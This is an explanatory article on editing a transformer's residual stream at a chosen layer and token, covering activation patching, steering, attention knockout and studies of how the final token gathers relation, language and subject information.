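# Choosing the Layer and Token Position for an Edit to a Language Model's Residual Stream

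## What does it mean to edit the residual stream at one layer and one token?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Almost all such models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. To get from the text to the probabilities, a transformer computes many intermediate vectors (lists of numbers). Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can pause it partway, change one of these vectors and let it continue. Researchers do this to find out where a model holds a piece of information and to change its behaviour in a chosen way without retraining it.

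Each such edit targets one layer, which is how far the computation has got, and one token position, which is the place in the text that the vector belongs to. The same replacement can change the answer from "Rome" to "Paris" at one layer and position and have no effect at another. The effect depends partly on the transformer's architecture, which is the same for every prompt, and partly on what the particular model has learned, which only experiments can show.

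### From a prompt to a grid of vectors

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A simple English word and the space before it usually form one token. Rarer words take several tokens. For example, StefanHex notes in a tutorial on the forum LessWrong that " ethernet" becomes " ether" and "net". The model stores one vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. A run begins with the embeddings of the prompt's tokens arranged in order, one per position. Some models add a second vector that encodes the position, while others introduce position later, in the attention step.

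All these vectors have the same number of entries. That number ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, also called layers. GPT-3 has 96 of them. A block computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them, so what earlier blocks wrote stays in the sum unless a later block happens to write its negative. The running sum at one position is that position's residual stream. Write $h_i^l$ for the residual stream at position $i$ after block $l$, with $h_i^0$ for the starting embedding. In the form that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give it, a block has two steps:

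$$m_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(h_1^{l-1}, \dots, h_i^{l-1})$$

$$h_i^l = m_i^l + \mathrm{MLP}^l(m_i^l)$$

(Modern models also rescale the input of each step to a standard size, which the formulas leave out.)

The first step, attention, is the only one that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. At position $i$, a head scores every position $j$ up to and including $i$ by comparing a "query" computed from $h_i$ with a "key" computed from $h_j$. It turns the scores into weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one, and adds to position $i$ the mixture

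$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, h_j^{l-1},$$

where $W_{OV}$ is a matrix that the head learned in training. The index $j$ never exceeds $i$, so information flows from earlier tokens to later ones and never back. The formula also has two places where an edit at position $j$ can act on a later position: it can change what the head copies from $j$, and it can change how much weight $j$ gets. An edit at $i$ itself changes the query, and with it what position $i$ collects from everywhere else.

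The second step, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), takes the vector at one position and adds its output at the same position. MLPs hold most of a transformer's parameters, and probably most of its stored facts, but they cannot pass information between tokens, as *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) points out.

After the last block, $L$, the model makes its prediction from the vector at the final position, $N$:

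$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{Norm}(h_N^L)\big)$$

Norm rescales the vector one last time. The matrix $W_U$ then converts the vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *VISIT* (2023) describes the same steps for GPT-2.

A run on a prompt of $N$ tokens thus fills a grid, $N$ positions across and $L$ blocks down, with one vector in each cell. An edit to the cell $(l, i)$ can alter only cells in later blocks, at position $i$ or to its right.

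### Three kinds of edit

The first kind overwrites the state with one from another run. The prompt whose run a researcher edits is the base prompt, and the prompt that supplies the replacement is the source prompt:

$$h_i^l \leftarrow h_i^l(\text{source})$$

Replacing the state with one from a second prompt is usually called activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation as other names for the technique. The replacement can also be a vector of zeros (zero ablation) or the average state over a dataset (mean ablation).

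The second kind adds a fixed vector $v$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

$$h_i^l \leftarrow h_i^l + \alpha v$$

When the aim is to push the output toward some behaviour, $v$ is a steering vector. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) presents a software library that has this edit built in and lets the user choose the layers.

The third kind removes a direction. Let $r$ be a vector of length one that stands for some property, for instance "this text is French". The edit subtracts whatever part of the state points along $r$ and leaves the rest alone:

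$$h_i^l \leftarrow h_i^l - (r^\top h_i^l)\, r$$

For example, suppose the state is (3, 4), the direction is (1, 0) and the source state is (−1, 2). Overwriting the state replaces both numbers and gives (−1, 2). Adding the direction with strength 2 gives (5, 4), and removing the direction gives (0, 4).

Overwriting a state is equivalent to adding the difference between the source state and the base state. That difference is specific to one pair of prompts, one layer and one token position. A steering vector is the same for every prompt and leaves in place whatever the prompt had already put there, so results from overwriting do not automatically carry over to steering. Removal also uses the same direction for every prompt, but the size of the change depends on how much of that direction is in the state, and the edit does nothing if the direction is absent. Later blocks can write the direction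 back into the residual stream.

All three formulas change the whole sum at one position. Many experiments instead replace the output of a single attention head or MLP, which is one term in that sum, and researchers may also call this patching "layer 15". The two kinds of experiment can give quite different results at the same layer and token, because replacing the whole state copies everything written at that position up to that depth in the source run, while replacing one MLP's output copies only that output.

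### Measuring the effect

Suppose the answer under the base prompt is "Rome" and under the source prompt "Paris". The logit difference is

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{Rome}).$$

Because of the softmax, the difference between the two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. A difference of 0 means that the two cities are equally likely, and a difference of 1 means that "Paris" is about 2.7 times as likely as "Rome". The measure also suits the architecture. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) shows that a logit is a sum of contributions from the embedding, each attention step and each MLP, so the difference between two logits splits up in the same way.

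To compare cells and prompts, researchers usually put the result on a scale from "no effect" to "full effect":

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{edited}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{base}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{source}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{base}}}$$

A value of 0 means the edited run gives the same result as the base run, and a value of 1 means it gives the same result as the source run. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), a study of small models trained on a problem in number theory, applies this formula to each cell and averages the values over 200 pairs of inputs.

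The flip rate, a cruder measure, is the share of test items whose answer changes from the base answer to the source answer after the edit. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports it as "interchange accuracy".

The two measures can part company. Say, with invented numbers, that the logit difference is −4 in the base run and +6 in the source run. An edit that brings it to −1 has a recovery of 0.3 and flips nothing, since "Rome" is still ahead. An edit that brings it to +1 has a recovery of 0.5, and now "Paris" is ahead. Two cells with rather similar effects would look like a failure and a success if the flip rate were the only figure. Nor does a positive logit difference guarantee that the model will print "Paris", because some third token may outrank both cities. A flip rate therefore depends on whether its authors compared the two candidates alone or took the top token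 of the whole vocabulary. (The choice between metrics, like the choice of prompt pairs, has a literature of its own.)

### One pair of prompts through the grid

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the method with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". This section uses the Colosseum prompt as the base and the Eiffel Tower prompt as the source. The two must have the same number of tokens, or position 5 in one run will not correspond to position 5 in the other. Whether they do depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. This section assumes a tokenizer that splits each landmark's name into four tokens, so both prompts have seven: "The", four for the landmark, "is" and "in".

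The experiment goes as follows.

1. Run the model on the source prompt and store the state in every cell.
2. Run it on the base prompt and note the logit difference.
3. Pick a cell $(l, i)$. Run the base prompt again, halt after block $l$, put the stored source state in at position $i$, and let the remaining blocks run.
4. Note the new logit difference, compute the recovery, and go on to the next cell.

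For a model with 12 blocks that makes 84 edited runs, or 91 with the embeddings included.

One cell measures how far the answer moves toward "Paris" when the state at one position and layer comes from the Eiffel Tower prompt and everything else comes from the Colosseum prompt. A large effect means that the state contained information that distinguishes the two prompts, and that the rest of the computation used it. The cell does not measure the effect of information the prompts share, such as that both are English sentences about a location, because the edit does not change it.

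A null result is harder to interpret. The state may not contain the difference, it may contain it at a depth where no later step uses it, or the edit may supply only part of what is needed. Overwriting the state at one of the landmark's four tokens leaves the other three unchanged, and if the model needs all four to recognise the building, each position will look irrelevant when edited alone. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this case to an AND gate, where restoring only one of two required components has no effect.

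We can predict some parts of the grid without an experiment. The first token, "The", is the same in both prompts and has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its state is identical in the two runs at every depth and overwriting it changes nothing. Overwriting "is" or "in" before the first block also changes nothing, because at that point their vectors encode only the word and its position. In the bottom row, after the last block, overwriting the final position reproduces the source run's prediction exactly, and overwriting any other position does not affect the prediction. As StefanHex remarks, overwriting all seven positions at once, at any depth, is equivalent to running the source prompt. Results in the interior of the grid depend on the model and the task.

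StefanHex's tutorial gives an example of an edit at one layer and one token. The original prompt introduces a woman called Alex Hart and later repeats "Alex", so GPT-2 predicts "Hart". The source prompt uses the surname "Carroll" instead. Replacing the state at the surname's position after block 6 with the corresponding state from the source prompt was enough to make "Carroll" the preferred answer, even though the edit didn't change the final token's state at that layer.

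### Layer numbers that differ by one

In that tutorial, "the block numbered 6" is the seventh block because the software counts from 0. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues reserve index 0 for the embedding, so the first block produces $h^1$. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) call the last layer of a 32-layer model layer 31.

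A second source of confusion is which side of the block the edit falls on. The state after one block is the state before the next, so "before layer 7" and "after layer 6" name the same vector. *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, part of the documentation for the widely used interpretability library TransformerLens, lists separate access points for the state entering a block, the state between attention and the MLP, and the state leaving the block. Dumas's library also separates inputs from outputs. In the Transformers library, the list of hidden states starts with the embeddings, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, so its index 7 is the output of the block that TransformerLens numbers 6.

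| State | Notation | TransformerLens | nnterp (Dumas) | Hugging Face hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | $h^0$ | entering block 0 | input of layer 0 | index 0 |
| After the first block | $h^1$ | leaving block 0 | output of layer 0 | index 1 |
| After the seventh block | $h^7$ | leaving block 6 | output of layer 6 | index 7 |

Token positions can shift in the same way, because some software adds a marker token before the prompt, which increases the position of every prompt token by one.

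In a model with dozens of blocks, an error of one layer often makes little difference, because many effects build up over several blocks. In a small model, the same error can lead a reader to attribute a whole step of the computation to the wrong block. For example, StefanHex repeated the surname experiment on a two-layer model, where the first block moves the first name's information to the surname's position and the second block moves the surname's information to the final token.

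## Why must an edit act through the final token to change the next one?

A transformer's last block outputs one state per token position. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) gives a formula in which the state at position $t$ determines the probabilities for token $t+1$. Only the final token's state, $h_N^L$, predicts a token that is not already in the prompt, so software that generates text ignores the other predictions. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes the final token as "solely responsible for generating the next token".

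An edit at an earlier position can therefore change the next token only by changing $h_N^L$. Only attention moves information between positions, so attention in a later block has to carry the change to the final token.

### Routes from an edit to the output

In a patched run, as *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) defines it, the model computes each state after the states that feed into it. Any state that does not depend on the edited vector, directly or through other states, therefore keeps its value from the base run.

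Suppose the edit is at position $i$ after block $l$. In each later block the change can stay where it is, because blocks add to a state without erasing it, or attention can copy it to a position further right. A route to the output is thus a sequence of positions, one per remaining block, that starts at $i$, never moves left and ends at $N$. Some routes go from $i$ to $N$ in a single hop. Others pass through tokens in between, and Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, call the collection of these indirect routes the "runway" between two tokens. They also prove a bound on how strongly one state can respond to a small change in another. For the final state and an edit at $(l, i)$ it reads

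$$\left\| \frac{\partial h_N^{L}}{\partial h_i^{l}} \right\| \le C^{\,L-l}\, \Big[(I + A^{L})(I + A^{L-1})\cdots(I + A^{l+1})\Big]_{Ni}$$

Here $A^t$ is the table of attention weights in block $t$, the identity matrix $I$ represents the residual stream passing a state on unchanged, and $C$ is a constant. Multiplying out the brackets gives a sum with one term for each way of staying or hopping, and each term is the product of the attention weights along the way. If the edit comes after the last block, only the identity matrix remains, and its entry in row $N$ and column $i$ is zero unless $i = N$.

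In the seven-token Eiffel Tower prompt, the landmark's first token is five positions before the final one. In a 12-block model, information at that token can reach the output by 4,368 routes from the embedding, 252 after block 6, six after block 10, one after block 11 and none after block 12. (With $d$ positions to cover and $R$ blocks left, the count is $\binom{d+R-1}{d}$, ignoring that a block has several heads.) Information at the final token has one route at every depth, which stays at that position.

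The number of routes is a poor guide to the size of an effect, because a route with tiny attention weights contributes almost nothing. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) derives a similar sum over routes from the embeddings to the output by treating the attention weights as fixed. A real edit also changes the weights. Even then, editing an earlier token after the last block has no effect on the next token, because no attention step remains. Before the last block, an earlier token's influence is rarely exactly zero, because the softmax gives every visible token at least a little weight.

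Indirect routes also limit what an edit can undo. If attention has already copied the landmark's city to the word "is", overwriting the landmark's tokens afterward leaves that copy in place. Lee and Clark point out that a later token can attend more or less to such an intermediate token, but it cannot select only the information that came from another token. In StefanHex's two-layer model, the surname was an intermediate token of this kind, so a sweep that edits only the first name and the final token would miss it.

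### Two curves with fixed ends

Researchers can run two sweeps over depth to see control pass from the rest of the prompt to the final token. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) defines them for three-digit addition in an 8-billion-parameter model. The first sweep overwrites only the final position after block $l$, and the second overwrites all the other positions after that block. If we plot the recovery from each sweep against $l$, the architecture determines the endpoints of both curves.

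After block $L$, the final-token sweep has a recovery of 1 and the other sweep a recovery of 0, as in the bottom row of the Eiffel Tower grid. At the embedding, these values are reversed if both prompts end in the same token. The final position then holds the same vector in both runs, so overwriting all the other positions is equivalent to overwriting every position, which reproduces the source output at any depth. The overwrite can also start at the first token that differs, because the states before it are identical in both runs.

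Prompts of different lengths can violate the condition on the final token. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes the starting state as a token vector plus a position vector, so in such a model the same last word has a different embedding at a different position. Chat models meet the condition more easily because their software ends every prompt with the same markers. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) examines Qwen3-4B, in which four tokens mark the change of turn and the last is "assistant", whatever the user asked.

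If the final-token curve runs from 0 to 1 and the other curve runs from 1 to 0, they must cross at least once. This crossover would occur even in an untrained model with random weights, as long as its logit difference is not the same for the two prompts. Flip-rate curves have ends at 0% and 100% only if the model also gives the expected answer to both prompts. Yan kept only pairs that the model had answered correctly.

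A strong effect at the final token in the last layers is therefore no evidence about what a model has learned. Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject of 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, restored single states, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. They called the strong effect at the last token in late layers "unsurprising". They also found a strong effect that the architecture does not require, at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. The noise had lowered the probability by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring one state at that site brought back 8.7 of those points.

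The same distinction applies to a control that Kulumba and colleagues ran. In the model they study, a trigger of nine Latin tokens at the end of an English prompt switches the output to French. They replaced the trigger's embeddings with noise and then restored states from the undisturbed run. Restoring all nine positions recovered about 100% of the effect from layer 0 on, as it had to, because the noise could alter only those positions. This is a good check on the code, but the result would have been the same however the model processes the trigger. Restoring only the last position is informative, although its recovery curve does not have to start at zero because the final token is itself part of the trigger.

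Finding the layer at which the curves cross, and how many layers the change takes, requires experiments. The curves cross near layer 16 of 32 in Yan's additions and around layer 18 for weekday questions in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026). In the trigger model, the last position takes over gradually across layers 3 to 7.

The length of the flat stretches before and after the crossing also has to be measured. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of instructions that forbid a word, reports a long flat stretch. Replacing the state at a single position with the state from a run without the instruction, after any of the layers 0 to 17, changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01. The paper's explanation is that later layers can still read the instruction from the other positions.

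### A toy model with three blocks

A model small enough to work out by hand shows what the curves can look like between their endpoints. It has two positions and three blocks, and each position holds one number instead of a vector. Position 1 stands for the landmark and holds +1 in the base run (the Colosseum) and −1 in the source run (the Eiffel Tower). The final token starts at 0 in both runs. Its number after block 3 is the logit difference, Rome minus Paris, so a positive value means "Rome". The base run ends at +1 and the source run at −1.

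In the first version, block 2 adds position 1's number to the final token and the other blocks do nothing. In the second version, block 1 adds 0.4 times position 1's number to the final token, and block 3 adds 0.6 times position 1's number. The table gives the logit difference after each possible edit to the base run.

| Overwritten | One copy: position 1 | One copy: final token | Two copies: position 1 | Two copies: final token |
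|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the embedding | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| After block 1 | −1 | +1 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| After block 2 | +1 | −1 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| After block 3 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The first and last rows are fixed and are the same for both versions. With a single copy, the landmark's token position determines the answer up to block 1, and the final token determines it from block 2 on.

With two copies, the final token already holds +0.4 from the Colosseum when we edit after block 1. Overwriting position 1 with −1 doesn't change that, but it makes block 3 add −0.6, so the result is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and the answer flips to "Paris". Overwriting the final token puts −0.4 there, but block 3 still adds +0.6 from the unedited position 1, so the result is +0.2 and the answer remains "Rome". The recoveries are 0.6 for position 1 and 0.4 for the final token, so neither edit fully controls the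 result.

A flip count would hide this. It would show position 1 in full control up to block 2 and the final token in full control after block 3, as if the last block had moved all the information, when block 1 moved 40% of it. If block 1 instead copied 0.6 and block 3 copied 0.4, the flip count would put the whole move in block 1. A modest change in the weights therefore shifts the apparent crossover by two blocks out of three. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of the same problem in real models. A yes-or-no measure can make one contributor among many look like the only one that matters because it happens to push the answer over the threshold. In their example from GPT-2 medium, a measure based on the correct answer's rank jumps around layer 15 and doesn't reflect the other changes in the logit difference.

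Averaging over many prompts does not solve the problem. A flip rate of 50% after some block could mean that the block has moved all of the information for half of the prompts and none for the rest. It could also mean that the block has moved about half of the information for every prompt, and small differences determine which answers flip. The distribution of recoveries across individual prompts can distinguish the two cases.

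The toy model is also simpler than a real one because its effects are additive, so the two recoveries always sum to 1. In a transformer, the landmark's position and the final token can form an AND gate, and then each edit fails on its own over a range of depths. If either position is enough, each edit succeeds on its own.

A strict criterion for success can also make both edits fail. If we count a flip in the two-copy version only when the logit difference falls below −0.5, no edit after block 1 or block 2 counts. Yan's criterion is also strict, because the model has to print the source prompt's exact sum. If several layers had moved the sum bit by bit, a patch in the middle would probably have produced some third number, and both success rates would have been low for a few layers. Yan found no such layers. I think this is better evidence for an abrupt change than comparing two candidate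 answers would have been.

### Conditions on the argument

The argument applies when the model's output is computed from the final token. Barbero and colleagues write that next-token prediction "usually depends purely on" that token's last state, which is true of ordinary text generation. Models that turn a text into a single vector for search may compute their output differently. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) describes getting that vector either by taking the last token's state or by averaging the last states of all $n$ tokens. With the average, overwriting an earlier position after the last block changes the output by one $n$-th of the difference between the new state and the old one.

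This requirement also assumes causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. BERT and similar models fill in a blank anywhere in a text, using attention that runs in both directions. An edit to such a model still has to reach the position where the model makes its prediction, but that position can be in the middle of the text, and the edit can come from either side.

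The fixed ends apply only to the prediction of a single next token. Once produced, that token can attend to edited states at earlier positions, including some that had hardly any effect on the first prediction. Yan lists multi-token answers as a case where the sharp boundary may not hold.

Finally, the ends are guaranteed to be at 1 only when the edit replaces the whole state, not just one component's output at the final token. When Kulumba and colleagues restored only the last MLP's output at that token, they recovered about 62% of the trigger's effect. Restoring the whole state after that block would have recovered all of it.

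A steering vector can affect the next token only through the same routes as any other edit, so adding one at an earlier position after the last block still has no effect on the next-token prediction. The other extreme cases of patching do not apply to steering. Adding a vector to the final token's embedding changes the state even if two prompts end in the same word, and adding one at every position cannot reproduce a source run, because steering has no source run. After the last block, adding $\alpha v$ at the final token shifts the logits by $\alpha W_U v$, apart from the rescaling by Norm. Whether the answer flips then depends on how far ahead the base answer was.

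## What does the final token collect from the prompt, and in what order?

Attention carries information from the other tokens in the prompt to the final token, and researchers can test what arrives at which depth in two ways. They can block the final token's attention to part of the prompt over a few layers and check whether the answer gets worse, or they can copy the final token's state into a run on another prompt and check which parts of the answer carry over. In most of the transformers tested, both methods suggest that the final token receives information about the requested attribute first and about the subject later.

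### Cutting the final token off from other words

An attention head uses a softmax to turn the final token's scores for the tokens it can see, $s_{Nj}$, into weights:

$$a_{Nj} = \frac{e^{s_{Nj}}}{\sum_{k \le N} e^{s_{Nk}}}$$

Attention knockout sets the final token's scores for some tokens to $-\infty$. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is 0, the final token receives nothing from those tokens, and the softmax scales up the other weights so that they still sum to one. If a head gives three tokens the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, knocking out the first raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4.

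*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should continue with "Apple". "Beats Music" is the subject, and the other words express the relation. The experiment has five steps.

1. Run the model on the prompt and note the probability $p$ of its answer.
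2. Choose a group of tokens, for instance those of the subject.
3. Run the prompt again. In every head of a few neighbouring layers, set the final token's scores for that group to $-\infty$, and leave all other connections alone.
4. Note the new probability $\tilde p$ and compute the relative change, $(\tilde p - p)/p$.
5. Move the window of layers one step deeper and repeat.

The experiments used 1,209 prompts that the 48-layer GPT-2 had answered correctly and 1,199 that the 28-layer GPT-J had answered correctly. Each cut spanned nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Cutting the final token off from the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Cutting it off from the other words reduced the probability by 35–45%, and this effect peaked at earlier layers.

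The window has to cover several layers because information can otherwise pass just before or after the cut. Cutting off the relation in GPT-2 had no significant effect with a single-layer window. Wider windows, up to 21 layers, all gave two separate peaks in the same order.

Even with a wide window, information can still reach the final token indirectly. In the example, the final token can pick up information about Beats Music from "owned" while the knockout hides "Beats Music" from it. Hiding the words outside the subject may therefore remove information about the subject as well as the relation.

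The first token of the prompt also distorts the percentages. In GPT models, hiding the first position does a lot of damage whatever word is there, and many of the prompts begin with their subject. When Geva and colleagues left the first position connected, hiding the rest of the subject lowered the probability of the model's prediction by up to 40% instead of 60%. Hiding the non-subject words in layers 5–20 of GPT-J lowered it by less than 5% instead of about 20%. The two peaks stayed in the same order, so the order is better established than the size of either effect. Subject information reached the final token at the same range of layers whether the subject came before or after the relation, so the order doesn't simply follow the order of the words.

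### The three-step account of factual recall

Geva and colleagues explain the two peaks with an account in three steps.

First, early MLPs add facts about the subject to the state at the subject's last token. Researchers checked this by multiplying that state by the output matrix, as if it came from the last block, and looking at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2, these included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper half of the network, close to half of the 50 tokens also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off ten early MLPs at this position reduced that share by about 88%, while switching off attention there reduced it by less than 30%.

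The final token receives the relation, then attends to the subject's last token, from which attention heads extract the one fact that the relation calls for. If this is right, the attention output at the final token should favour the answer over every other token in the vocabulary in at least one layer. It did so for 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 and 76.7% in GPT-J. Hiding the subject from the final token lowered the GPT-2 figure to 30.2%, and hiding the other words lowered it to 31.5%. The heads do more than pass on the most prominent fact, since the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens that the subject's own state favoured when the heads extracted it.

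About 30% of the GPT-2 prompts show no such event. The test is strict, because several layers could each raise the answer a little without any one of them putting it first. MLPs at the final token also passed the test for 31.3% of prompts, and for many of these, an attention step had either already passed it or never did. The account therefore describes the most common way these two models recall a fact, but there are others.

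### Moving one prompt's question into another prompt's run

Attention knockout tests whether the final token receives particular information at a given depth, while activation patching at that token tests what information it has already received. Suppose that by layer 15 the final token's state encodes the question but not yet the answer from the text. Patching that state into another prompt's run at the same layer should then make the model answer the first prompt's question about the second prompt's text.

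Variengien and Winsor (2025) found exactly this in *Look Before You Leap* and called it request-patching. They built 15 datasets covering six kinds of task: question answering, translation, factual recall, variable binding, repeating a pattern, and type hints in program code. Every prompt combines a context with a request, such as a story about a veterinarian called Christopher in Valencia and the question "What is the city of the story?". Any request in a dataset makes sense with any context in it, so the researchers know the correct answer when they combine the context of one prompt with the request of another.

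Suppose the base prompt asks for the main character of a story set in Paris, and the source prompt asks for the city of the Valencia story. In Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the result depends on the layer of the patch:

- Before layer 13, the model still names the character in the Paris story.
- At layers 15 and 16, it answers "Paris", which is the source prompt's question applied to the base prompt's story. It does so as reliably as it answers unedited prompts.
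- After layer 27, it answers "Valencia", with more than 80% of the probability that it normally gives a correct answer.

The accuracy of the mixed answer jumps from zero to its full value between layers 14 and 15. Variengien and Winsor suspect that the model processes the question gradually, over several layers, at the question's own tokens, and that the jump marks the point where attention carries the result to the final token.

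They repeated the experiment on 18 models with between 125 million and 70 billion parameters, using only the 106 combinations of model and task where the model was right more than 70% of the time. In 98 of these, the mixed answer reached at least 70% of the normal probability of a correct answer. This figure uses the best layer for each combination, so the layer that works may differ between tasks. In Llama 2 70B, however, the best layers for all tasks lay between 39 and 43. Request-patching failed on an abstract version of the pattern task in large models, perhaps because the task is so simple for them.

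In one of the question-answering datasets, the question comes before the story in some prompts and after it in others. The patch also worked between the two formats, so the state represents what the question means, regardless of its position in the prompt.

A patched run mixes states that never occur together naturally, so the model could produce the right answer through a mechanism it doesn't normally use. Variengien and Winsor checked this in Pythia-2.8b by writing out the mixed prompt and running it without a patch. The attention heads that contribute to the answer behaved almost the same in both runs, though their direct effect on the output was about 11% weaker in the patched run.

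### Output language first, then the word

A patch can separate two parts of a translation prompt, the target language and the word to translate. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B prompts with five example translations followed by a new word. In one pair, the base prompt asks the model to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese, and the source prompt asks it to translate the German word for "book" into Italian. They replaced the base prompt's final-token state with the source prompt's, one layer at a time, and averaged the results over 200 pairs.

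At layers 0–11, the model still produced the Chinese word for "lemon". At layers 12–16, it produced "limone", Italian for "lemon", and at later layers it produced "libro", Italian for "book". The study gives both 16 and 17 as the start of the last range, probably because the change is gradual. It also suggests that information about the word enters the final token over layers 16–20. An early version of the study, *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* (2024), reports the same behaviour in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Llama 2 70B.

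The Chinese word for "book" did not become the main answer at any layer. By the time the final token holds the source prompt's word, it also holds the source prompt's language, and the patch transfers both. To get "book" in Chinese, Dumas and colleagues had to edit a different position, the last token of the word to be translated. They replaced the state there at a chosen layer and every layer after it, which worked when the first layer replaced was any of layers 0–15. It stopped working at about the depth where the patch at the final token begins to transfer the word, so both experiments indicate that the word reaches the final token at about that depth.

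### Relation, language and fact in multilingual models

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, applied the same method to facts in ten languages. They paired English source prompts with prompts that differ from them in some respects and match them in others. The table gives an example of each kind of pair, with the answer that a patch in the middle layers can produce. The models are EuroLLM (42 layers) and XGLM (32 layers).

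| Source prompt | Base prompt | Answer after the patch | What the patch transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | The language spoken in Germany is | Berlin | The relation, but not the subject |
| France's capital is | El idioma oficial de Francia es ("The official language of France is") | París | The relation, but not the output language |
| France's capital is | La capital de Alemania es ("The capital of Germany is") | Berlin, in its English form | The output language, but not the subject |

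The layers at which each kind of answer appears show that the final token collects the relation first, the output language second and the fact last. From the layer where the fact arrives onward, the patch reproduces the source prompt's answer. The reverse combination in the third row, "París" in answer to the Spanish question about Germany, was rare. It would have required the final token to hold the source's fact before the source's language.

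The two research teams describe their results as conflicting. Dumas and colleagues found that the language comes before the concept and say that Fierro and colleagues observed the opposite. Whether the results conflict depends on what counts as the concept in a factual question. The order is reversed if the concept is the relation, but the language comes first in both studies if the concept is the answer the model finally gives. Fierro and colleagues suggest that the final token first assembles the task and then applies it to something in the prompt. In translation, the output language is the main part of the task, so we would expect it to arrive early.

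The knockout results for XGLM and EuroLLM are less clear. Hiding the subject did the most damage in the later layers, as in GPT-2. Hiding the other words did the most damage in XGLM's early layers but still had an effect through the last layer. In EuroLLM, the damage from hiding them peaked once in the early layers and again in the late ones. At the late peak, the final token could be reading the output language from those words, or subject information that has spread to them. Knockout can't distinguish these explanations because it removes everything the final token would have read from a word. Patching with well-chosen pairs of prompts can, so it is better evidence on this point.

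In mT5, the third model in the study, relation and language arrive at about the same depth rather than separately. One network (the encoder) reads the whole prompt before a second (the decoder) writes the answer, and the decoder's last token receives the relation at layers 15–21 and the language at roughly 15–19. Fierro and colleagues point out that every decoder layer receives the same finished encoder states, so reading one part of the prompt early has no advantage. In an ordinary language model, the states of the earlier tokens keep changing from layer to layer, and the best time to read the subject is after the early MLPs have added facts to it.

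### Which attention heads do the collecting?

A head's output at the final token is a weighted sum over positions, so its effect on the answer splits up by position as well. Leaving aside the final rescaling, position $j$ contributes

$$c_{t,j} = a_{Nj}\, w_t^\top W_{OV}\, h_j^{l-1}$$

to the logit of token $t$, where $w_t$ is the row of the output matrix $W_U$ that belongs to $t$. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, used this to classify heads in Pythia-2.8b on hand-written prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". For each head, they added up the contributions to the correct answer from the subject's tokens and from the relation's tokens, and averaged them over prompts with the same relation.

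In a subject head, the subject's contribution is more than ten times the relation's. Such a head extracts a particular kind of fact about the subject, regardless of the relation in the prompt. One head in layer 22 raises "basketball" but no other sport. When the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises "basketball".

In a relation head, the ratio is reversed. The head attends to words such as "country of" and raises the scores of many countries, without favoring the right one. Replacing the outputs of the main relation heads with those from prompts about other subjects did not change the model's average performance.

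Mixed heads read the correct answer from the subject and a range of candidates from the relation. Even the part that comes from the relation's words often favors the correct answer, apparently because information about the subject has already spread to those words. MLPs at the final token also boost candidates that fit the relation.

Groups of heads can identify the answer together even if no single group does so alone. Suppose the subject heads add 2 to the logits of both "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add 1.5 to both "Italy" and "Spain". Each group alone leaves a tie, but together they add 3.5 to "Italy", 2 to "Rome" and 1.5 to "Spain".

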